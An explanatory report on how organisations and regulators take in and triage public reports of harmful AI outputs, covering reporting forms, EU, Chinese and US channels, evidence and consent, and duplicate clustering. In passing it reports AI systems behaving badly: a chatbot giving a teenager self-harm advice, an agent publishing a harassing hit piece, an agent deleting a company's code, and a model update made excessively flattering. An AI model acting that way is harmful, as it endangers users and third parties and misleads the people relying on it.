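# Intake and triage of public reports of harmful AI outputs

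## What counts as a report, and where reports go now

A public report of a harmful AI output is a message from someone outside the team that runs a reporting channel, telling the team that an AI system did something harmful. The sender may be a user, a parent, a journalist, or a stranger shown in a fabricated picture. Developers test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, but an outsider often sees a harm first because it happens in their home or inbox. During intake, the team receives the report and records its details. During triage, the team sorts reports by kind and urgency to decide who reviews each one and when.

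Suppose a parent reads their fifteen-year-old's conversations with a chatbot and finds that it gave the child advice on self-harm. The parent submits part of the conversation through the company's web form. At intake, the company records the text, the product, the date, the child's age and the parent's contact details. Staff then look for other reports of the same underlying problem and group them into a cluster. They rank the cluster against other waiting cases, and the risk to a child should put it near the top. A reviewer reads the conversation and judges what went wrong. If the reviewer thinks the child may be in danger now, or lacks the training to tell, the reviewer escalates the case to someone with more expertise or authority, inside or outside the company. Engineers fix whatever let the chatbot answer as it did, and somebody replies to the parent.

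Real cases won't follow that order. The parent probably needs a first reply with a crisis line number within minutes, long before anyone checks for duplicates, and the fix may take months.

People who handle reports distinguish an incident from a flaw. An incident is an event in which an AI system has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. The advice to the teenager counts as one even if the child never acted on it, provided it broke the company's own rules. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of the system that allows such events to happen, such as a tendency to become less cautious late in a long conversation. A researcher can report a flaw before it has hurt anybody. Usage varies, though. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), a study of how to set up such systems in the United States, also counts near misses as incidents, meaning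 events that could have caused harm but did not. In one hospital study it cites, under 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI, but if they are, a channel that accepts only completed harm turns away most of the reports people could learn from.

### Private chats, circulating content and agents

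The parent's report concerns output from a private chat. The evidence is in one account and on the company's servers, and the person reporting may not own the account. A pasted excerpt can leave out earlier turns that explain the answer, so the reviewer usually needs the full log and a lawful way to read a child's conversation.

AI-made content circulating elsewhere poses nearly the opposite problem. When a sexual deepfake of a pupil goes round a school, hundreds of people may have the image without any of them knowing which tool produced it. The social network hosting the image can take it down but can't change the generator that made it. The generator's developer can do that but has no power over the copies, so a report that reaches only one of the two companies can at best fix part of the problem.

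A person harmed by an AI agent may also have no relationship with any of the companies involved. An agent is an AI system that acts on its own through software, for example by sending messages, running code or publishing pages. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is a first-person account by such a victim. The agent's character came from a short file in plain English, which one commentator quoted there considered very tame, with no instruction to be malicious. The blogger concluded that personalised harassment is now "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective", but could not settle whether the operator had steered the attack or the agent had drifted into it. The operator came forward; otherwise, the logs needed to settle the question would have stayed on a stranger's computer. Agents also harm their users. Wei and Heim mention one that accidentally deleted all of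 a company's code.

### Why a social-media flag is a poor model

A flag is a report made with a button inside a product, usually with a category and little text. Flags work tolerably on social networks because, unlike in a private chat, the moderator can open the post the user saw, the post stays the same during review, and removing it stops more people from seeing it.

Chatbots usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one try and a dangerous one on the next. The answer also depends on the earlier conversation, anything the product has stored about the user, instructions the user never sees, and which version of the model was running that day. A reviewer who types in the prompt and gets a harmless reply has therefore learned little. If a model gives the harmful answer once in every 200 tries, a reviewer who repeats the prompt ten times has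 a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 600 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once. But if a million people send that prompt, about 5,000 of them will get the harmful answer.

Deleting the conversation doesn't help much either, because the teenager has already read it and deletion may destroy the evidence. Changing the model's training, its standing instructions, or a filter that screens its answers could protect the next teenager. But any of these changes can make other conversations worse, for example by making the chatbot refuse to talk to someone in distress who needs it to. In a related comparison of safety with security, Wei and Heim say that developers can often patch a security hole but may not be able to fix a safety problem as easily by changing the model.

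### Older reporting systems

Fact-checking organisations run tiplines, which are phone numbers or chat accounts where people forward doubtful content for checking. People repeatedly send in the same rumour in slightly different forms, so the fact-checkers can group the copies and send one answer to many people. This approach suits circulating deepfakes much better than private chats, because two conversations may show the same flaw but have almost no wording in common.

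In content moderation, social-media companies find and act on posts that break their rules. Posts flagged by users and by software go into the same queue, and moderators decide whether to keep, restrict or remove each one. Content moderation offers many lessons about handling large volumes of reports, but fewer about fixing a model.

Drug-safety reporting collects reports of suspected side effects from patients, doctors and manufacturers once a medicine is on sale. One report seldom proves that the drug caused the harm, so analysts look for patterns across many. The public's share of reports can be small. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, because the law requires them to.

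Crews and other aviation staff can report errors and near misses to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the airlines, may not use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

### Seven choices in the design of a channel

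Wei and Heim drew on nine safety-critical US industries, including nuclear power, pesticides, rail and healthcare, to identify seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. The parent's report to a chatbot company illustrates each one below.

| Dimension | Options in Wei and Heim | The parent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning, for the company; the parent may want accountability |
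| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | A third party writes to a company |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Near miss or harm event, depending on what the child did |
| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
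| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential at most, since the company needs the account |
| Action afterwards | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | The company may share or disclose; regulatory action needs an authority |

A "hazard" is a condition in the system, roughly a flaw, and a "situation" is that condition when the system is exposed to the outside world. For example, a weakness in a chatbot is a hazard, and the same weakness in a product that teenagers use is a situation.

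The choice of goal constrains most of the other design choices. A system can in principle serve both learning and accountability, but Wei and Heim found that few do, because the two goals favor conflicting designs. A company that may be fined for reports it volunteers will stop volunteering them. Wei and Heim suggest several systems with one goal each. The aviation system owes much of its success to having NASA collect the reports while another agency holds the power to punish.

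The aviation model may not work as well elsewhere, though. When the Federal Railroad Administration copied it, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing. The developers compete hard, share little about their models and have almost no labour unions, which help to run one of aviation's other voluntary programmes. The harms from their models are also spread across every trade that uses a chatbot. These problems mainly affect reports that companies and their staff make about themselves. A parent who reports a harmful output doesn't risk a fine and will often want someone else to be fined, so there is less reason to keep regulators from seeing reports from the public.

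### Companies, bounties and databases

The most direct way to report an answer in a private chat is through a button beside it or a form on the company's site. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, describes its procedure in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Anyone may send a notice about content that breaks the law or the company's terms. Staff aim to review notices and user reports as quickly as possible and, "as appropriate", the company tells the reporter whether it took enforcement action. Enforcement can include warning users or closing their accounts, stopping people from sharing particular content, blocking search results, and removing forum posts.

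All of those actions apply to a user or a piece of content, so the procedure looks like one for a platform that hosts other people's posts. In the parent's case, no user misbehaved, and the model needs correcting. OpenAI says that its safety teams keep refining their policies, processes and tools, which may well include such corrections, but it does not commit to telling the person who filed the report about them. Other developers might offer the parent no form at all. Wei and Heim report that some have no channel for users or the public to report harm, and that existing forms do not always capture what harm occurred. Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to set up channels for users.

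Bug bounties are standing offers of money to outsiders who find flaws. Software companies developed them for security holes, and some AI developers now also pay for ways of defeating a model's safeguards. The company can repair the flaw and pay the finder under terms it sets. Participants are usually specialists who can document the steps that produce the failure, which a parent with a screenshot generally can't do. Wei and Heim think flaws that only experts can discover may need a channel separate from the public's.

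Independent incident databases accept submissions from anyone and publish those that pass their filters. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. They can publicise a case but cannot order a company to hand over a log or change a model. Wei and Heim found that the databases' entries often lack the detail needed to learn from a failure. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society rather than industry or government.

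Counting entries is also a bad way to measure harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a monitor that classifies events in news articles as AI incidents or hazards. One entry, *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), covers a campaign in which the Chinese authorities removed or penalised more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps.

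New independent sites keep appearing. In July 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) described a website where the public can report worrying behaviour by AI systems. Two hotlines where AI agents can report other agents followed in September, according to *Got a rogue AI?* (Euronews, 2026). One of them also takes reports from people, according to the Ukrainian-language article *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026).

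### Public authorities

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024) lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the public body that checks whether products on sale comply with the law. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance and handle them under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not require it to rule on each one.

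The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for some AI systems, and complaints about those go through the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. The complainant writes in any official EU language, names the country where the incident occurred, describes the alleged infringement in detail, and must give a name and contact details. The AI Office issues a reference number, treats the complaint as confidential, and tells the complainant if the matter is outside its remit. It may refer the case to a national authority if the complainant consents.

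The AI Office's remit mainly covers two groups of AI systems, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The first is systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The second is systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. A complaint about a chatbot made by the company that trained its model therefore belongs with the AI Office, while one about a companion app running on another company's model will normally belong with a national authority. Few parents will know which kind of system they are dealing with. They must also allege a breach of the Act, and describing the harm alone may not be enough.

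Insiders have a separate route, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which is open only to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or of systems within the AI Office's remit. They may stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected insiders against retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act.

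The two tools also cover different subjects, which may matter more for AI harms than the difference in anonymity. The public complaints tool excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which set out the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. Insiders can report these infringements, and businesses that build products on another company's model can do so through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A parent can use the public form to complain about the chatbot as a product, but not to allege that its maker neglected its duties for the underlying model, even though the problem often has to be fixed in the model.

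China's channel is broader and less formal. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, opened a special area for AI in its existing reporting centre in June 2026. Its notice, which appears in English in GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"* (2026), invites the general public to report by telephone on 12377, through a website or an app, or on the social networks Weibo and WeChat. It sets out 14 categories in two groups of seven:

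- Violations by AI services: failure to register a large model; weak security review and filtering; unsafe training data; data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from); missing labels on synthetic content; use of AI for illegal activities; poor security management of open-source models.
- Harmful content and products: distorted versions of classic works and "digital trash"; false information; impersonation; violent or vulgar material; violations of minors' rights; AI-run accounts that pose as crowds of real users; violations by AI products and applications.

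The parent's case fits at least one category, the rights of minors. Others, such as unsafe training data, cover things that hardly anyone outside a company could observe, so the list seems better suited to inspectors than to the public. That fits the portal's origin in a national campaign, reported in MLex's *Chinese regulator launches reporting portal for AI-linked violations* (2026). Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) dates the start of the four-month campaign to the end of April.

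The Cyberspace Administration can investigate and penalise companies. On 6 July it announced results from the campaign's first phase that involved Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* (2026). The published totals don't separate public reports from the regulator's own inspections, so it is unclear how much of this began with a member of the public. Most reports about online content in China go to platforms rather than the regulator. In the month before the campaign, the regulator's own centre handled 453,000 reports and local offices handled 487,000, which left about 94% to the platforms, according to the regulator's figures in GMTEight's *In April of this year, a total of 16.861 million reports* (2026).

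New York's whistleblower portal is for people with inside knowledge. In September 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers and others with information about possible violations to use it, anonymously if they wished, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Her office is seeking reports of AI development practices that may break state or federal law. It can bring civil cases over privacy, fraud, hacking and poor data security. From 1 January 2027 it can also sue large developers that fail to disclose their safety measures or report incidents quickly, as the state's RAISE Act will require. In November James added a unit to protect residents from AI harms, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026).

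SB 53, a California law of September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state and also creates a hotline for the public. Each new channel reaches people the others miss, but also makes it harder to see all the reports together. Wei and Heim cite US cybersecurity as a warning, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, and the fragmentation makes the data difficult to combine.

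## Designing the form and the way in

A parent who wants to report what a chatbot told their child will answer only a few questions. The reviewer would like to know which model gave the response, what came earlier in the conversation and whether the child is safe now. Each question the company adds gives the reviewer more information but makes the parent more likely to abandon the form.

Das NETTZ's German study *Between Click and Consequence* (2025) gives a rough estimate of that loss. Researchers showed social-media users content that courts had already judged criminal, and had them report it through simulated versions of the menus on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants could use the quick route for breaches of a platform's own rules or the legal route under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how platforms handle illegal content. The legal route uses legal terms and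 may require a written justification. Participants abandoned 27% of the legal reports and 4% of the quick ones.

The form probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Participants chose their own route, and only 2% to 11% of them, depending on the platform, chose the legal one, so the 27% comes from a small and perhaps unusual group out of 2,040. The real loss could be larger, though, because the simulation left out the step where real users enter their names, which had put off some people in interviews.

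A long menu of categories drives people away and gives the reviewer unreliable data from those who stay. Of the 117 people who gave up, about a third no longer knew how to continue and about a quarter felt overwhelmed by the options. More than a quarter of all participants chose an unrelated category for content that was plainly an insult, a threat or hate speech. Das NETTZ recommends a drop-down menu of reasons with an optional text box.

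Asking reporters for too much information may also break the law. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta demands more information from people reporting illegal content than the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*. The Commission also objects to unnecessary steps and "dark patterns" (designs that may confuse or discourage users), according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

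The effort of filling in a long form used to put off careless reporters, which was the form's one clear merit, but AI has weakened that effect. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines an AI-written security report to the open-source project curl in which the faulty function, the crash and the technical readings were all made up. Curl stopped paying for bug reports in February 2026. Later reports were much better, but Stenberg still calls them "easy to generate" and "hard to process". Software can fill in 50 fields as easily as six, so a long form now mostly deters people like the parent.

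### Twelve existing forms compared

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, then designed their own form. The parent would never come across some of the 12. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University helps researchers and software makers handle security holes, and CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency. MITRE ATLAS collects attacks on AI systems, and 0DIN is Mozilla's bug bounty for AI. The OECD entry is a framework that some governments use internally, with no public form.

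| System | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws (via Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | 11 | No |
| Anthropic, security flaws (via HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | 13–19 | 11 | No |
| OpenAI, Report Content | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | 21 | No |
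| Google, AI security flaws | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 | No |
| AIAAIC Repository | 9 | 10 | 9 | No |
| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | 9 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 | No |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No |

Forms in the 12 systems have between 7 and 53 fields, with between 4 and 20 required. Three of the systems accept anonymous reports. Longer forms don't reliably collect more kinds of information. The AI Incident Database covers nine kinds with 19 fields, while OpenAI's security form covers 11 with seven.

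Longpre and colleagues identify five problems, one of which is that the channels are hard to find. Many AI researchers they spoke to were unaware of them or did not know which one applied. Scope is often unclear too. Google, for instance, defines four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its security programme and handles complaints about content elsewhere. Each system also sorts flaws and harms into its own categories, which are hard to match with those of other systems.

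Most forms have a field for the model's name but leave the details that matter most to the reviewer to free text, if they cover them at all. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it on a website, through a programming interface or inside other companies' products.

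Recipients also rarely pass reports on, so someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to fill in several forms. Only CERT and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients consider this critical for setting priorities. In the comparison, only the AI Incident Database is marked as telling people what to do about child sexual abuse material, though Google directs researchers to a separate route for illegal content.

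The survey gives a good picture of what specialists face but is less useful for understanding the parent's problem. Three of the four developer forms are for security flaws, and only OpenAI's Report Content is for general users. Longpre and colleagues counted fields but did not measure how many people finished each form. They looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some have probably changed since.

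### How the FLARE-AI form works

The idea of a standard form is older than FLARE-AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* traces it to a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI, and Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed standardised reports and a centre to route them. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations about their own design between June and August 2025. Their list of consultees includes 14 academics, nine people at AI developers, and others from safety groups, incident databases, security coordinators, bug-bounty platforms and policy bodies, but it has no category for ordinary users.

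Reporters wanted few questions and recipients wanted many. The form tries to satisfy both by showing people only the questions relevant to their case. It has eight steps, and the first consists of three yes/no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm, for example to people, rights or property?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

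If a reporter answers yes to the third question, the form stops and shows guidance on where to take the report. The first two answers sort all other reports into four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. They also determine which later questions appear, so a reporter who sees no malicious use doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods.

The reporter then names the affected system, with "unknown" as an option, and picks a broad kind of harm. Picking "psychological", for instance, opens narrower choices such as harassment. An early version put these categories at the end, but Longpre and colleagues moved them ahead of the written description to guide what people wrote. Severity has separate scales for the individual and for society, because flattery or subtle misinformation may do little harm to one user but a lot across millions.

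Six fields are compulsory: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the classification, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. With the optional questions, the form has 17 to 30 fields, depending on earlier answers. The paper isn't entirely consistent about what is required. One passage in its appendix gives six to eight required fields, and contact details are optional even though a reporter identifier is compulsory.

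At the end, FLARE-AI gives the reporter a machine-readable file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each fact in a standard way and links related facts. A sample report about someone extracting part of a model's internals lists the model as GPT-3.5-Turbo, the severity as high and the prevalence as uncommon. A recipient's software can use these labels to sort the report before anyone reads it. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy. The reporter can download the file and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list.

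That last option barely works yet. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), which announced the system's release in July 2026, describes it as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations. The people consulted came mainly from North America and Europe. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates to future research, and the test users they describe were security researchers filing flaws they had already found. Nobody has shown that six required fields bring in more reports than ten, or that a parent could finish the form. The second yes/no question looks especially hard to answer, since someone with bad intent could use almost any flaw and a parent has no way to judge.

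### Content first, questions later

On fact-checking tiplines, the user first forwards the doubtful message to a WhatsApp account, and a chatbot with a menu then asks for whatever is missing or brings in a person. Meedan's *Insights from 5,700 fact-checks on the WhatsApp Business API* describes how four news and fact-checking organisations worked this way from October 2019, taking more than 180,000 submissions in four languages. Meedan, a non-profit that makes software for fact-checkers, intends the bot to show people how the service works, connect them to an editor, and reduce the number of submissions that nobody can act on.

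The order in which a reporting channel collects information matters because some people give up partway through. A tipline receives the content first, so the team still has it if the person stops answering questions, whereas an abandoned web form usually leaves the team with nothing. The content alone may be enough to start work on a circulating deepfake. A screenshot of a private chat is much weaker evidence because it rarely shows the model's version or the earlier turns.

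People need help to explain what went wrong. *WeAudit* (2025) found that all 11 users observed testing AI image generators struggled to say which part of a picture was harmful and why, even when they sensed that something was off. The tool developed after this study asks users in stages what they noticed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a fixed output would look like. Developers may not adopt the suggested fix, but it often reveals what the person was objecting to. A bot could ask these questions one at a time.

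Examples need more care. Some users in *WeAudit* relied so heavily on the examples they were given that they mostly tested variations on them. A menu of familiar harms could likewise steer reporters towards problems the company already knows about.

### Flag, form, email or messaging account

People need to find a reporting form before they can fill it in. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, notes in *Boosting safety online microtutorials* that in an earlier trial, 35% of people who did not report harmful content said that not knowing how to report it was a barrier.

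The placement of a report option can by itself greatly change how many people use it. Ofcom's *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content* describes an experiment in which adults were randomly assigned to different versions of a mock video platform. Each person saw six clips, half of them potentially harmful. When the report option was behind a three-dot menu, 2% of participants reported anything. A visible flag raised that to 6%, and adding a prompt whenever someone disliked or commented on a clip raised it to 22%, with no drop in accuracy. People in an experiment may report because they think they should, but that is unlikely to explain all of an elevenfold difference. A prompt that appears every day would probably become less effective.

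Under a German law that the DSA has since replaced, Facebook kept its legal complaint form separate from its ordinary flag, while YouTube and Twitter built theirs into the flag. Facebook received comparatively few complaints, and critics blamed the separate form, according to the trade publication Digiday. Facebook's second report under the law listed 1,048 offences, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) found that reporting channels were still hard to reach on every social media platform it tested.

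AI products have similar problems. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 generative AI products that ask for feedback and found hard-to-spot entry points and unclear terms. The four main ways to submit a report differ as follows.

| Way in | Reach | Evidence captured | Cost to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag in the product | People using the product | The exact answer, plus the conversation and version if the product attaches them | Low per report, but many flags say little |
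| Web form | Anyone who finds it | What the reporter types or uploads, in a fixed order | Moderate; questions need testing and upkeep |
| Email | Anyone who finds the address | Free text and attachments, often incomplete | Low to open, high to sort and follow up |
| Messaging account | Anyone with the app, including people who don't use the product | Forwarded content, then answers to a menu | High at first; someone must build the bot and staff the conversations |

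Anthropic offers the first and third of these, a thumbs-down button and a safety email address, according to ConductAtlas' *Reporting Mechanism for Harmful Outputs*, an archived copy of Anthropic's policy with commentary. Anthropic's *Blocking and removing content from Claude* says the company wants emailed reports to include "enough detail for us to replicate the issue", which is a lot to ask of a parent. An organisation's administrator can switch off the button for every member, according to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Claude Console*.

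A thumbs-down can also mean that an answer was dull. Companies use these ratings to improve their models, sometimes with bad results. Frik and colleagues note that in 2025 OpenAI named a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one reason an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. A "this could hurt someone" option would separate the parent's report from complaints about tone.

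OpenAI, by contrast, expects too much from people who use its public form. On its *Report Content* page, it asks for web addresses where available and, if the reporter thinks the content is illegal, a detailed explanation that names the law if possible. It warns that it may be unable to act without enough information. A private chat has no public address unless the user creates a shared link. Anyone can then report the conversation without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, so a parent with access to the child's account could use a shared link to send the evidence.

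A company needs a flag inside its product for users and a web form for everyone else. An independent body can't add a flag to someone else's chatbot, so its best option is probably a form plus a messaging account.

### Evidence and consent

To reproduce a harmful answer, the reviewer has to rebuild the conditions that produced it. The product already holds most of the details.

| What the reviewer needs | Why it matters | Best source |
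|---|---|---|
| Model and exact version | Behaviour changes between versions | Product |
| Access route | A website, an app and another company's product may use different instructions and filters | Product |
| Full conversation, files and stored memories | Earlier material can change the answer | Product, with permission |
| Time | Staff can find the log and the settings in force | Product |
| Location | Local law and emergency services differ | Product roughly, reporter exactly |
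| What happened to the person | It largely determines urgency | Reporter |

Only the last row depends entirely on the reporter, so a short form should use its questions for that. Developers asked Longpre and colleagues for a session link that the product generates automatically, which would save people from copying anything. The product should also save the evidence when the user presses the button, in case someone deletes the conversation before a reviewer opens it. If a companion app runs on another company's model, the app's maker may have the conversation while the model's developer has details of the model, and the reviewer may need both.

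The convenience reduces users' privacy. A long conversation with a chatbot may cover the user's health or name their friends, and one click can send all of it to the developer. When a Claude user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation, according to its privacy policy as archived by ConductAtlas (2026). The French developer Mistral AI tells reporters in *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* that they are granting it a worldwide right to access the reported input and output to improve its services.

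According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company separates feedback from the user's identity before using it, and leaves out raw material from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied it into the chat. It may still train models on the feedback where the law allows. Both protections make safety work harder. A reviewer who sees only the separated copy can't warn the parent, and if an agent misbehaved because of something it read in a connected file, the report may lack the text that caused the problem.

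A better consent screen would show the reporter what the company will receive and ask about each use separately. Reporters give up much less by letting staff read a conversation to investigate a danger than by letting the company train on it or share it. They could also remove names, though every cut risks losing the message that explains the AI's answer. Consent is harder when a parent files the report, because the conversation belongs to the child. The company needs a rule for this before the first such report arrives, and the rule shouldn't delay giving out the crisis line number.

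### Material that nobody should upload

Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime whatever the motive, and the law can cover images made by AI. A sexual deepfake of a pupil may well fall under such laws, so a worried classmate who attaches it to a report could commit an offence and leave the recipient holding illegal material. A warning on the confirmation page comes too late, because by then the image may be on a server, in a backup and in several inboxes.

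The question therefore has to come before any upload button. The child-safety experts Longpre and colleagues consulted also wanted the warning to appear when someone picks a broader category, such as harm to children, because people describe the same image in different ways. Developers asked for a second check at submission to confirm that nothing illegal is attached.

The experts recommended two tracks. The reporter takes the prompts and images to a body such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The technical team receives a separate report, without the prompts or images, that names the model that produced such material. Some experts would remove the free-text box from this second report, because even a description might amount to distributing illegal content. FLARE-AI as described blocks these reports and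 points people to the authorities, so it seems to have adopted only the first track. This is legally safer, but the developer may learn of the flaw later or not at all.

Email and messaging accounts are badly suited to screening files, because senders attach them before anyone can ask a question. A tipline can put a warning in its greeting and set its software not to open or download images until the sender has answered its questions. Lawyers would have to decide whether that is enough in each country. For reports about sexual images, a web form with no upload button is safer.

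### One report in three forms

Suppose the parent finds the self-harm advice at turn 52 of a 60-turn conversation and reports it the next morning.

With a bare flag, the parent presses a button under the answer and chooses "harmful". The reviewer receives the category and one paragraph of text, which the AI could have written for a child in danger or for a novelist doing research. The reviewer can log the flag, check whether the paragraph breaks the rules and compare it with other flags, but can't tell how urgent it is or write back to the parent. Typing the child's last message into a new chat will probably produce a harmless reply.

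The six-field form adds an email address, the product's name, the fact that harm has occurred, the kind of harm, the date and a description. The description reads, "My child is 15 and it gave her advice on hurting herself." The reviewer can now put the case near the top of the queue, send a crisis line number and ask whether the child is safe. The reviewer still can't reproduce the answer without the first 51 turns of the conversation and the model's version, so they have to ask for a link or permission to open the log.

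On the full form, the parent could also give the link, the version, the access route, the country and the steps that led to the answer. The reviewer could then replay the conversation from turn 51 on the same version about 600 times, the number needed to catch a rare fault. Running the same test on the current version would show whether the problem persists. But the parent probably won't know the version, and could only guess if asked how common the flaw is or whether criminals could exploit it.

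A flag could attach the log and include just two questions: whether anyone is in danger now, and how to reach the reporter. This would give the reviewer most of what the full form does, and the parent could finish it in under a minute.

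## Grouping duplicates and ranking reports by urgency

The parent's report joins a queue of others, most of them about much smaller problems. If the parent says someone is in danger now, a person should read the report immediately, before software groups it with others. A report grouped under "known problem, fix under way" may wait days for a human reader, even though the second teenager to get the same advice is in as much danger as the first.

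Grouping duplicates helps with less urgent reports because the team investigates each problem once and sees roughly how often it comes up. Researchers have measured how well grouping works on fact-checking tiplines.

### How software finds duplicates

Fact-checkers call the task of grouping duplicates claim matching. Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues (2021), in *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking*, define it as finding pairs of messages whose claims a single fact-check can answer. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two messages match. In their data, two almost identically worded messages warned people not to believe a fake picture, but one picture was of Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the other was of the cricketer Virat Kohli, so each needed its own fact-check. A single fact-check could answer two differently worded warnings about catching the coronavirus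 from a barber's towel.

Grouping on a tipline takes five steps:

1. A language model turns the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Messages with similar meanings get similar lists, ideally even when they are in different languages.
2. Software compares the new embedding with those of earlier messages and finds the closest one.
3. If the two are similar enough to pass a threshold, the new message joins the earlier one's cluster. Otherwise it starts a cluster of its own.
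4. A person confirms that the messages in the cluster make the same claim.
5. The team sends its answer to everyone in the cluster, and to anyone whose message joins later.

The second step usually uses cosine similarity, which treats each embedding as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point the same way. For embeddings a and b, it equals a·b / (|a| × |b|). To get a·b, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results; |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so a threshold of 0.9 would group them. The lists (3, 4) and (5, 0) score 15 / 25 = 0.6 and would stay separate.

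Embeddings also make the search for duplicates fast enough to be practical. A tipline that receives 38,000 different messages has more than 700 million possible pairs, too many for a large model to process one by one. An embedding model processes each message once, turning it into a list of numbers, and comparing these lists takes very little time.

Meedan says its Check software, which many tiplines use, gained automatic matching of similar claims in 2020. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) describes a demonstration in which someone asks a tipline about alkaline foods and COVID-19 and immediately gets a fact-check, because the organisation has already answered that question. Such a fast reply presumably skips the human check in the fourth step, which seems a reasonable risk when the worst outcome is an irrelevant article about food.

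### How accurate the matching is

Matching tools used to work much better in English than in most other languages. Kazemi and colleagues built a model for English, Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Tamil by training it on translated sentences to imitate a strong existing model. Native speakers then labeled 2,343 pairs of messages, most of them chosen because the team's software had rated them fairly similar. The speakers judged only 6% of the Bengali pairs and 21% of the Hindi pairs to be very similar. The new model beat two leading multilingual models, LASER and LaBSE, in every setting.

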